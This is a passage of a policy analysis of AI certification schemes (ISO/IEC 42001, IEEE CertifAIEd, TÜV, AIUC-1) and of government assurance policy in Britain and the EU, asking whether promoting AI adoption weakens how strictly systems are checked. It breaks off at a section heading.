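Accurate information about an AI system's quality is most useful when the system is bad. In the experiment behind *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to spot lies with an AI's help. When they relied on a poor AI without knowing its quality, they did worse than they would have alone. Their results recovered once the researchers told them how well the AI performed. A good AI helped them whether or not they knew it was good. A certificate given to both good and bad systems would leave out the information that helped participants here, which was that the AI was poor.

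Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, simulated a market. In each round, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied how many of the ten were poor. Each system's quality depended on its accuracy and its data. Some participants saw no scores for accuracy or data quality, some saw only the accuracy score, and one group saw both.

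Seeing the accuracy score led participants to choose better systems, but not to use AI more often. Their results improved enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, though the benefit shrank when poor systems dominated the market. Participants who saw both scores avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned roughly 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision.

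This is evidence against a simple form of the first premise. Good information improved people's choice of AI without increasing their use of it, and even full information left many reluctant. A ministry promoting AI adoption that counted only how many people used it would have judged the accuracy scores a failure, although they left users better off. The experiment used free, truthful scores, so it shows what an accurate label could achieve but provides little evidence about a seal from a certifier that might be lax.

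None of these experiments seems to have compared buyers' responses to two AI certificates that differed only in how strictly the certifier had checked. Researchers could do this cheaply by describing the same AI product as certified after either a questionnaire or independent tests, with similar logos. If willingness to buy rose equally in both cases, the second premise would be doubtful. Researchers could also show a further group only the logos, to see whether people look for the difference when nobody points it out.

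### Professional buyers

Most AI certificates are aimed at companies and public bodies, which might look more closely than shoppers do. They can employ security specialists, ask for the report behind a certificate and refuse to sign a contract until they get it. There seems to be no survey of how many purchasing teams read these reports, or whether those that do can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

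The closest evidence comes from the interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap*. Interviewees thought that labels would help decision-makers without deep technical knowledge, because a label is quicker to absorb than a longer report. That convenience also lets a buyer skip the report. Interviewees disagreed about whether third-party certification was preferable to a company certifying itself. DeepDelver, an anonymous seller, met some corporate customers who just ticked a box and others who asked for the evidence behind the report, but one seller's experience cannot show which kind is more common.

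A few careful readers might be enough to keep a certifier strict. If 200 hospitals buy the same product and each has only a 2% chance of reading the audit report closely, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. But that hospital will have done work that the others skipped, so it has little reason to publish what it finds, and confidentiality terms may prevent it from doing so.

### When a lax mark sells as well as a strict one

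When buyers cannot tell a strict test from a lax one, the lax test brings in more business, as in the earlier example of 1,000 sellers. The experiments suggest that buyers cannot tell the difference in many first purchases, because they have little to go on except the mark. They can judge better when they buy a product repeatedly and its faults are visible.

Certifiers could make their strictness easier to see by publishing how many applicants fail and how certified products perform when re-tested. Pfeuffer's participants easily used a graded label, and the accuracy scores in the simulated market helped people avoid bad systems. But grades can also be inflated, and voluntary ones will mostly appear on products that do well. A government would have to make the label compulsory, as the United States did with EnergyGuide, for buyers to see the poor grades too.

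## What private AI certificates promise and what they check

AI companies can choose between several private certificates, which differ in what the assessor examines and who supervises the assessor. The schemes' rules and sales pages show how much each scheme requires on paper and what its assessors could gain, but not how often an assessor passes something that should fail. Because applicants pay for the established schemes and the owners or certifiers also promote them as a way to spread AI, these documents cannot be used to separate the effect of payment from that of promotion.

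The table compares four schemes. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations, and IEEE CertifAIEd covers products. Germany's TÜV testing companies announced the fourth, a certificate, in September 2026. Dashes mark missing information.

| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE CertifAIEd | TÜV certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales claim | Businesses can adopt AI agents with confidence | Customers can trust how an organisation manages its AI | Customers can review a product faster | People can have more trust in AI |
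| What the assessor examines | An agent's response to attacks, plus policies and technical records | An organisation's procedures | A product's transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Apparently data security and correct answers |
| Who writes the standard | AIUC, with outside contributors | ISO and IEC | IEEE | — |
| Who approves assessors | AIUC | National accreditation bodies, though accreditation is optional | IEEE | — |
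| Who pays | Applicant | Applicant | Applicant | — |
| How long it lasts | One year, with tests every three months | Three years, with yearly checks | — | — |
| Are refusals, withdrawals and reports public? | One registry entry, for the company Ada, shows no report or test results | Certifiers confirm a certificate's status on request, but reports normally go only to the applicant | — | — |

### Certificates for an organisation's procedures

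An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first decides which of its activities the certificate will cover. An auditor then reads the organisation's written procedures for managing AI, interviews staff and looks for records showing that people follow the procedures.

The standard does not set a maximum error rate for an AI system. Suppose one company lets its customer-service chatbot give wrong answers about refunds up to 5% of the time, measures the rate every month and finds that it is 4%. A second company's chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time, but nobody there keeps records or is responsible for errors. The first company could earn the certificate and the second could not, even though the second has the better chatbot. An auditor who made these decisions would be applying the standard correctly.

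The error rate is left open for a good reason: a hospital and a games company need different limits. Procedures also matter more when products change quickly. If a company replaces the model behind its chatbot, last year's test results may no longer apply. A company with a working procedure will test the new model before customers use it. The certificate is evidence that such a procedure exists, but it provides little evidence about how any particular model behaves.

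According to a brochure from the German certifier DEKRA, a management-system certificate usually lasts three years, and auditors return in the first and second years. Each of these visits covers part of the system, and together they cover all of it. A separate group at DEKRA, rather than the auditors who spent days with the client, reviews the audit report and makes the certification decision.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for certifiers. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which already covers impartiality and requires different people to carry out the audit and make the certification decision. The newer standard specifies what auditors need to know about AI and how certifiers should work out the length of an audit. This should make it harder for a certifier to win clients by sending unqualified auditors or rushing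 the audit.

Certifiers were issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so in this case the written requirements for checking became tougher as the market grew. But ISO/IEC 42006 still lets applicants choose and pay their certifier, and it adds no error-rate requirement for AI systems. It also binds certifiers only where someone enforces it, usually an accreditor that reviews their files and watches some of their audits.

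More firms are entering this market. O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reported that the American accounting firm Aprio won accreditation in July. BSI advertises accreditation from American, Dutch and British bodies. Three accreditors may catch more problems than one would, but BSI presents the number to customers as a mark of quality, and the number doesn't show how many applicants BSI refuses.

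### Seals for AI products from IEEE and TÜV

IEEE CertifAIEd assesses a particular product against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE writes the criteria and trains and authorises the assessors. The scheme examines the product more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does, but it focuses on ethics. A loan-approval system could explain its decisions clearly, treat groups of applicants alike and still be poor at predicting who will repay. IEEE also certifies individuals under the same name, but employing a certified person does not make a company's product certified.

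The planned TÜV certificate may promise more. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* ("Meant to strengthen trust", 2026), the programme should help people who wonder whether they can safely give an AI sensitive data and whether its answers are correct. An audit of procedures can't establish whether the answers are correct. TÜV's assessors would have to test the AI on questions with known answers, decide how many errors to allow, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model. They would also have to state which subjects the test covered, because a chatbot that is reliable on train times may be unreliable on drug doses.

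Germans know TÜV from car inspections, so its seal might sell well regardless of the test behind it, as the results of Wischnewski and colleagues suggest. But the TÜV companies have a large business outside AI that a scandal could damage, which gives them a reason to be strict.

### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in July 2025 with a more openly promotional purpose than most schemes have. Its stated aim is to "unlock the next wave of AI progress" (Gallin, 2025). John Bautista, a lawyer who helped create the standard, told Goldman (2025) that companies need one clear standard that "makes adoption massively simple".

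The fullest account of the process comes from ElevenLabs, a certified company that makes AI voice agents. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, by its employee Limebear, describes 51 requirements divided into 130 controls. The controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Half are compulsory, and whether the rest apply depends on what the agent does.

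Certification has four stages. First, the applicant signs a contract and learns where its agent and policies fall short. Second, it fixes those gaps. Third, AIUC attacks the live system, trying to make it invent facts, leak data, misuse the software it controls or obey instructions hidden in the text it reads (prompt injection). Fourth, an auditor reviews the evidence. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally approved to audit, says the evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. The applicant receives a full report and, if it passes, a certificate and a badge for its sales material.

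Accounts differ on who decides whether to issue the certificate. Limebear says the auditor does. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* says that AIUC issues it, while the auditor gathers evidence and writes the report. If Zeltser is right, someone other than the auditor makes the decision, as ISO's rules for certifiers require. But AIUC has itself tested the agent and may sell insurance for it.

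AIUC also approves the auditors. Unlike an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, it has no outside accreditor overseeing it, so it calls AIUC-1 a standard on its own authority. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AICPA, the American accountants' body, had partnered with AIUC on a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. If licensed accountants sign the resulting reports, their profession's rules and peer reviews could provide some outside supervision, though AICPA also owns SOC 2, the kind of report at the centre of the allegations against Delve.

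The applicant chooses its auditor from firms that include Schellman, BSI and Sensiba. Zeltser warns that auditors competing for repeat business may look less closely. The warning applies mainly to the review of documents and records, because AIUC tests every agent itself. An applicant that moves from Schellman to BSI changes who reads its policies, but AIUC subjects its agent to the same attacks. Switching to a more lenient auditor therefore helps an applicant less than it would in a scheme that leaves everything to the auditor.

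Schellman tells customers that it works only as an assessor, never as a consultant, and so has no conflicts of interest and does no "upselling". Staying out of consulting removes one well-known conflict, but a firm that hopes to sell a client several certificates still has more to lose by refusing the first. When Schellman became the first firm authorised to audit for AIUC-1, its chief executive, Avani Desai, welcomed the chance to offer "the most complete suite of AI certification services on the market".

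### The speed of certification and the scope of the certificate

Limebear says certification typically takes four to eight weeks. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* gives five to ten weeks for organisations that already have some AI governance. These times are short but believable for testing one product, and much longer than the few days Delve advertised.

The certification times for ElevenLabs' customers deserve more suspicion. A company that builds its own agent on the ElevenLabs platform can start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, according to Limebear. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks, and its engineers needed less than two hours to set up the tests. It makes sense not to re-test a shared component, but the remaining requirements may cover the customer's own instructions, data and connections to other software, which largely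 determine what an agent will say to a house-hunter or do with their details.

Applicants also help decide what the certificate covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company can choose which of its products to submit and, to some extent, which tools and data count as part of it. A company could certify an agent that only answers questions and then display the badge beside one that issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the report names the agent, tools, model versions and data flows they will use.

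Applicants can meet some requirements without testing their systems. According to CompliancePoint's summary, the controls against catastrophic misuse and cyberattacks require applicants to "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser also notes that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and harm to society. The scheme's written requirements may therefore be weakest for the most serious harms. This could be for practical reasons, since a start-up cannot easily test whether a customer-service agent would help someone make a weapon. But a buyer who sees only the badge will not know which requirements were met with documents alone.

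### What thousands of attacks can reveal

Certified companies often publish how many tests their products went through. ElevenLabs' agents had 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. TechIntelPro's *UiPath achieves first AIUC-1 certification for AI agent security* gives a figure of more than 2,000 for UiPath, which sells software that automates office work. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced more than 900 for one of its own agents.

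These figures do not show that ElevenLabs faced a test six times as hard as KPMG's, because the agents do different things and a thousand tests may be a thousand separate attacks or fifty attacks each worded twenty ways. They also do not show that AIUC has reduced its testing over time, even though KPMG's announcement came six months after ElevenLabs took out its insurance. To find out whether the test has become less rigorous, someone would have to run the same agent through an earlier and a later version of it.

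If an agent fails none of *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate on tests of that kind is below about 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is one in 300 for 900 tests and about one in 1,900 for ElevenLabs' 5,835. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category would have about 417 tests and a limit of about one in 139.

That calculation assumes a perfect score. Limebear and KPMG report how many tests the agents underwent, but not how many they failed or how many failures AIUC allows. Limebear does say the scheme produces pass and fail rates for each risk category, so a buyer could ask for them.

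The publicity for Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a joint interview with AIUC and Schellman, claims that nobody can turn this test into a cheap commodity because an agent either passes thousands of attacks or doesn't. The attacks are harder to fake than board minutes. But AIUC still has to choose the attacks, judge whether an evasive answer counts as a failure and set the pass mark, and it could make any of these choices more lenient without reducing the number of tests.

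According to Zeltser, AIUC repeats its tests every three months between annual audits. This is a strength because developers change agents often and attackers invent new tricks, so a yearly test would soon be out of date. The certificate reflects the annual audit, and Zeltser suggests also asking for the latest quarterly results.

AIUC may also revise the standard every quarter. This lets it cover a newly discovered attack within months, whereas an international standard usually takes years to change. But AIUC could also drop a requirement that too many applicants failed. Buyers could better judge whether a revision had strengthened or weakened the standard if AIUC listed what each version added and removed, and published the share of existing certificate holders that met the new requirements at the first attempt.

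### Contributors that hold the certificate

Several companies that help to shape AIUC-1 also hold the certificate. ElevenLabs advises on the requirements for voice agents. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, calls itself certified and a "founding technical contributor". UiPath (2025) announced in November that it had become a founding contributor, and it later earned the certificate. KPMG earned the certificate first and then joined the consortium that advises on the standard. KPMG and AIUC's joint announcement also mentioned a possible "broader assurance relationship" between them.

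These companies know how agents fail, and a standard written without them would probably miss important attacks. They also know which requirements their products already meet, so they have a reason to favour rules that require little change from them, like many in the forestry industry's scheme.

This doesn't necessarily make the standard easier to meet. A company with an expensive safeguard may want the standard to require it, because smaller rivals would then have to buy one too. The consortium also includes buyers. It grew from more than 50 founding members in late 2025 to more than 250 members by August 2026. Most are heads of security at large companies, who would suffer from a weak standard if they relied on it. The membership list alone doesn't show whose advice AIUC follows. A record of which companies supported and opposed each proposed requirement would show more.

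### The case for letting an insurer certify

AIUC answers doubts about its independence by pointing out that it also deals in insurance. Rune Kvist, its chief executive, told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". An insurer loses money on every successful claim, even if the public never hears about it, whereas a certifier that earns only fees loses money on a false pass only if people find out and stop trusting it.

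In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist's co-founder Rajiv Dattani applied this reasoning to the desire for adoption. He said insurers want AI companies to grow, because growth brings in premiums, so they don't want onerous requirements that have little to do with risk. They don't want lax requirements either, "because they're the ones paying". The host, Nathan Labenz, was sympathetic and disclosed that he had invested in AIUC.

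This is a serious argument that a promotional purpose can support rigour. An insurer gains from adoption only if premiums exceed claims, whereas a ministry that counts how many companies use AI gains as much from a bad system as from a good one. Dattani adds that AI makes it possible to price a risk before losses build up, since insurers can feed the results of thousands of simulated attacks into their pricing models. Insurers therefore need accurate results and, unlike most people who see a badge, employ specialists to study them.

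Insurers also have reason to be careful about AI. S&P Global cites a report that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to limit what they pay for claims involving AI. If ordinary policies exclude such claims, AI companies will want separate cover, and insurers can require them to pass a demanding test to get it.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes building public policy on the same incentive. It argues that developers should not choose their own safety auditors, and that compulsory liability insurance would make insurers risk their own money on their assessments of risk. The proposal depends on the assessor or its employer having money at stake.

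### Who pays when a certified agent causes a loss

Stan (2026) writes in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that AIUC "also underwrites the risk" and that customers of a certified agent have cover through Lloyd's of London. Lloyd's is a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, provide the capital to pay claims. A smaller firm can often design, price and sign a policy on a syndicate's behalf in return for a commission, while the syndicate pays the claims.

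Other AI insurance works this way. According to AgentInsured's *Lloyd's London market AI insurance capacity 2026*, the start-up Testudo offers cover using capital from Apollo, which manages Lloyd's syndicates. AIUC's arrangement looks similar. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) says traditional insurers back the policy, and Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* says "leading insurers" offer it, without naming them. Those insurers would therefore probably bear most or all of an insured loss, and it is unclear whether AIUC would pay any of it.

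How strongly insured losses discourage AIUC from certifying an unsafe agent depends on the share of claims it pays itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that certifying and insuring such an agent would earn AIUC $60,000 in fees and commission and add $200,000 to the claims insurers can expect to pay. AIUC would lose $140,000 on average if it paid all the claims, but gain $40,000 if it paid a tenth of them. It would have to pay more than 30% of the claims for the insured losses alone to give it a reason to refuse.

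According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders argue that losses on certified agents would hurt the company directly. Even if AIUC pays no claims, heavy losses could lead the insurers to withdraw, leaving AIUC with no insurance to sell. This is a reputational incentive like any other certifier's, except that the insurers judging AIUC are better informed than other certifiers' audiences.

The audience may still need years to notice a problem. Suppose an insurer covers 50 agents, each with a 2% yearly chance of a claim under strict testing and a 4% chance under lax testing. The insurer would see two claims or fewer in 92% of years under strict testing and 68% of years under lax testing. If it saw one or two claims in the first year, it could not tell which kind of testing it was relying on.

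An insurer can also profit from a risky agent by charging more to cover it. Kvist expects the premium to reflect how safe an agent is, much as drivers pay less to insure a car with airbags. The badge looks the same whether an agent barely passed or did very well. If certified companies published their premiums, buyers would learn more from them than from the badge.

Caps and exclusions reduce the incentive further. AgentInsured reports that the insurers Beazley and QBE limit AI-related payments under their cyber policies to about 10% of the policy's total. An insurer with such a cap has little reason to care whether a loss is just above it or a hundred times larger. ElevenLabs' policy covers leaked data and financial losses from invented facts, which customers can notice and quantify. If a criminal uses a certified agent to attack a stranger, the victim may have no claim under the policy.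 Insurance is thus a weak check on catastrophic harms, the same harms for which documents alone may satisfy AIUC-1.

The order of events also weakens the claim that insurance keeps AIUC strict. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* (2025) shows that Ada, a maker of customer-service agents, had an AIUC-1 entry by 22 July 2025. The first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1 took effect in February 2026, for ElevenLabs. So for about seven months AIUC had at least one certified company but no risk of claims under such a policy, though it may still have been careful because it expected to sell insurance later.

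The founders' historical examples differ from AIUC in who paid the tester. Dattani points out that insurers once funded both the standards and the auditors, as they did with the laboratory behind the UL safety mark on electrical goods. Kvist told Goldman that independent bodies crash-test cars, "not Toyota". American car insurers pay for a leading crash-test programme, and carmakers cannot hide a bad result by switching testers. An AIUC-1 applicant signs a contract with the company that will test it and does not have to announce a failure.

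The security specialist Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that combining roles gives AIUC a conflict of interest at every step. As Zeltser describes it, AIUC writes the requirements, approves the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Combining testing with insurance could be an advantage if AIUC paid a large part of the claims. Otherwise, the insurance mainly gives AIUC a second source of income from each agent it passes.

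### Certificates without a failure rate

Ada's registry entry gives the date it was created or renewed, but no expiry date, test result or audit report. An AIUC-1 certificate lasts twelve months, so anyone reading the entry after July 2026 could not tell from it whether Ada's certificate was still valid. Ada could show a customer its report privately, but a researcher comparing many certified agents would have to ask each company for its report.

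Company announcements don't show how many applicants fail, because a company that fails has no reason to issue one. If AIUC had certified 40 agents, the announcements would look the same whether it had 40 applicants or 80. Neither the absence of a public refusal or withdrawal nor the list of well-known certificate holders is therefore evidence of how strict AIUC is.

Even a published pass rate would be hard to interpret, because AIUC-1 applicants learn about their gaps and fix them before the tests that count. A strict certifier could therefore pass nearly everyone who stays to the end. TRUSTe made the same point when it said that every successful applicant had to change something first. It would be more useful to know how many agents failed at the first attempt, what their makers changed, and how many applicants gave up.

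A data leak at a certified company wouldn't prove that its certificate was a false pass either. The leak might involve a product outside the certificate's scope, or be one of the rare failures that the test allows. Researchers would need to compare how often leaks occur at certified companies and at similar uncertified ones, and account for the possibility that more careful companies are more likely to apply.

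A direct check would cost much less. An outside team could pick certified agents at random, repeat 200 of the attacks on each and compare the results with AIUC's. Suppose AIUC had reported that an agent failed 1% of attacks, and the team would dispute that figure if the agent failed six or more of the 200. The team would wrongly dispute it less than 2% of the time if the true rate was 1%, and would catch the understatement 94% of the time if the true rate was 5%. The team would have to test the same version of the agent as AIUC did, since developers may have changed it afterwards.

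## Government policy: AI assurance, the EU AI Act and audits of frontier developers

Governments that promote AI seldom depend on fees from the companies they want certified. Their policies are therefore more direct evidence of how promoting adoption affects rigour than the rules of private schemes, where payment by applicants may also affect it. This evidence mainly concerns stringency, because laws set out what companies must do but specify less about how carefully anyone will check. A government that wants faster adoption can lower a requirement, postpone it or never impose it. Counting every delay as a loss of rigour would exaggerate the effect of wanting adoption, because a postponed requirement still takes effect eventually.

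### Britain's plan for an AI assurance profession

The British government sees AI assurance both as a way to speed AI adoption and as a valuable industry in itself. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government counts 524 companies in the assurance market. They added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the government says this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years.

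These figures are forecasts rather than targets, and they vary. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, a June 2026 announcement from Britain's professional body for computing, repeats the £18.8 billion. It also quotes Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, as saying the market could grow six-fold, which would make it about £6 billion.

Neither forecast measures rigour. Assessors would earn £10 million from either 200 assessments at £50,000 each or 2,000 at £5,000 each, so a minister who judged the policy by the size of the market could not tell thorough checks from cheap ones done in bulk.

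The roadmap says that the quality of assurance services is "currently unclear", and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. That figure covers tools, so it does not measure how often auditors fail.

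The government considered three ways to raise quality. It could certify individual assessors, certify the processes they use (such as a bias audit), or have UKAS accredit their firms. It chose to start with individuals and work towards a recognised profession. Accreditation needs standards, and few exist for AI assurance. Certifying a process might suggest that experts agree on the best method when they don't, and would make the method harder to change later.

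Time and cost also counted against certifying processes. The roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international cybersecurity certification scheme, where approval takes six months to a year on average and the price has deterred many firms. This is the only reason that concerns uptake, and it concerns the uptake of certification, not of AI. Nothing in the roadmap suggests that ministers chose a profession because accreditation would have slowed the spread of AI.

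Certifying assessors does not guarantee that they will do good work. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified and still filed false readings. In King's laboratory study, however, auditors lost their bias when they belonged to groups with strong norms, which is roughly what a profession is supposed to provide. Much will depend on whether the new body can strike off a careless assessor. The roadmap lists quality, skills, access to information and innovation as barriers to a good assurance market, but it does not mention that companies usually choose and pay their own assessors.

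The roadmap also does not cover the certification of AI products, though it says its proposals would complement a product scheme if one emerged. An employer buying recruitment software may one day be able to hire a registered auditor to examine it, but the government is not planning a certificate for the software itself.

In June 2026 the government set up a consortium, led by BCS, to begin building the AI assurance profession. It has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to work out what information assessors need from their clients. BCS says this work will support the government's "wider mission to boost AI adoption". The founding members include BSI, which sells AI certificates, and UKAS, which charges certifiers for accreditation, while BCS offers its own qualifications. These bodies know the subject, but they would also gain from a bigger market. The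 Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and two independent experts have less at stake. techUK leads an advisory group to represent the companies that build, buy and use AI, according to its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

By September 2026 the code and the framework were still in progress, and there was no professional body to set and uphold standards, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The same page describes a new Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which is meant to give assurance a stronger scientific basis and bring assurance tools to market faster. Better measurement would remove one of the roadmap's objections to accreditation. Britain has not yet set requirements for AI assurance, so it has not lowered them. The adoption goal could still affect those requirements when the consortium's successors decide how hard the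 professional exam should be and who fails it.

### Which AI systems an outside body must check in Europe

The European Union has gone much further and written its requirements into law in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates the Act's aims as promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI" and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

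Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are parts of products that other European laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices. Others have sensitive uses listed in the Act's third annex. Makers of both kinds must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, human oversight, risk management and other matters. Who checks compliance depends on the system.

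| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Listed uses in hiring, education, credit, infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be the maker if harmonised standards cover all the AI requirements |

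A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised. A maker that follows one can presume it meets the law's requirements. Without such standards, a maker of biometric systems must go to a notified body.

Software that ranks job applicants must therefore meet a demanding written standard, but its maker decides whether it complies, though public authorities can investigate later. In the terms used for private schemes, stringency is fairly high, but strictness depends at first on the seller's honesty. Energy Star's early years, when the agencies mostly took manufacturers' word that their products qualified, give some idea of the risk.

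The original Act's stated reason for limiting outside assessment, at least for an initial phase, is that certifiers have little experience with risks of this kind. The wish for adoption may also have influenced this arrangement. The Act allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but the 2026 amendments did not do so, and biometrics remains the only listed use for which the EU designates notified bodies.

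A system carries the same CE mark whether its maker or an outside body assessed it. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, but ordinary buyers could easily miss it.

### Acceptable risk and deserved trust

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and sets requirements to reduce the risk to a level the authorities accept. It then treats systems that meet those requirements as trustworthy, to encourage people to trust and use them.

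Lawmakers and experts judge on other people's behalf whether a risk is acceptable, but the people affected decide for themselves whether to trust a system. The research that Laux and his colleagues review on AI in public services suggests that this trust depends on much besides acceptable risk, including what people think of the institution using the system. Claimants who distrust a welfare office might distrust its software even if it is fully compliant. More worryingly, claimants who like the office may trust software that doesn't deserve it. Laux and his colleagues conclude that the EU is overselling what its regulation can do.

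One reply to this criticism is that a law needs a threshold somebody can apply. An assessor can compare an error rate with a limit, but cannot certify that the public ought to feel confident. The criticism therefore applies less to the Act's requirements than to the promise attached to them. A promotional purpose can also mislead buyers without making a test any easier. Visitors to websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal took it as a sign of general good conduct, and buyers may likewise take a CE mark as a recommendation, when it means only that a system's maker or a notified body found the remaining risk acceptable.

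### What Europe postponed and what it lowered

The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, before most of its high-risk rules had applied. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules were due to apply.

The European Commission based its case on consultations which, it said, had revealed problems that could jeopardise the application of the Act. Countries were late in designating authorities and conformity assessment bodies, and the harmonised standards were not ready. This argument is serious because a maker of face-recognition software that has no standards to follow needs a notified body, and if its country has not designated any, it may be unable to sell a good product. Medical device makers had already faced a similar shortage of certifiers.

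The Omnibus contains much more than a delay. The table lists the changes most relevant to rigour.

| Change | Effect on what the Act demands |
|---|---|
| Rules for the listed high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 | Postponed by 16 months |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 | Postponed by 12 months |
| AI in machinery leaves most of the Act, and the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | Moved, and possibly lowered |
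| The Commission can limit duties that a product law already covers equally well | Possibly lowered, although the overall level of protection may not fall |
| A product that needs outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference no longer makes the AI in it high-risk | Lowered for these products |
| Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified quality system, previously reserved for the smallest | Lowered |
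| Firms must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level | Lowered |
| The Act now bans AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent | Raised |

The core requirements on data, accuracy and oversight remain, so most of the Omnibus delays the rules without weakening them. The clearest reductions are in paperwork and training requirements, and the law explicitly cites the burden on smaller firms as a reason for the training change. The preamble states throughout that protection must not fall, but a statement of intent is weak evidence that it won't.

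A delay can also exempt some systems permanently. Under the Act, a maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start can keep selling identical units afterwards without "the need for additional certification". Postponing the start by 16 months therefore extends this exemption to designs first sold during those months. For example, hiring software that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market for years without a conformity assessment.

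This exemption ends if the maker significantly changes the design. AI companies change their products often, so the exemption will matter more for AI built into equipment that stays the same for a decade. The original Act also required systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030, regardless of when they first went on sale.

The change to the rules for machinery was the most disputed. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standards, says the amendment appeared at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. Supporters argue that manufacturers would otherwise have had to satisfy two sets of rules for one machine. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, says the change will save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. The association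 represents companies that would benefit, and "up to" allows for much smaller savings.

Removing a duplicate check does not reduce rigour if the remaining check covers everything that both did. Machinery inspectors are used to checking guards and emergency stops. A robot arm that recognises people with a camera could pass those checks and still fail to detect someone in dark clothing, because its maker trained it on too few examples. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must add requirements for such risks to machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Nobody can say whether the move lowered the standard until the Commission has written them.

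The new definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk, is also stricter than it looks. It covers any AI whose failure would endanger people, whatever purpose the maker declares. Otherwise, it relies on the declared purpose and excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

### Who will carry out Europe's assessments

The Omnibus also tries to increase the supply of notified bodies. A certifier seeking approval under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and undergo one combined assessment where the product law provides for it. Bodies already approved under product laws can assess AI in those products if their existing approval covered certain requirements for notified bodies, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Union says the combined procedure will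 speed up approval and keep the same level of scrutiny. It could do both by removing repetition, but an authority short of certifiers has a reason to approve a doubtful one.

The Commission itself will be responsible for the pre-sale assessment of AI systems that need an outside assessment and come under its AI Office. Many come under the Office because one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Such a company cannot threaten to switch to a more lenient certifier, but its assessor will belong to an institution that also promotes the uptake of AI.

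Researchers could have an independent team re-test systems that the Commission had passed and similar ones that private notified bodies had passed. If the Commission had passed more systems wrongly, competition for clients could not be the reason. This comparison could become some of the best available evidence on whether a promotional purpose weakens rigour. It would be imperfect, because the Commission and the private bodies would differ in expertise, and few systems may qualify.

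### The testing companies' objection

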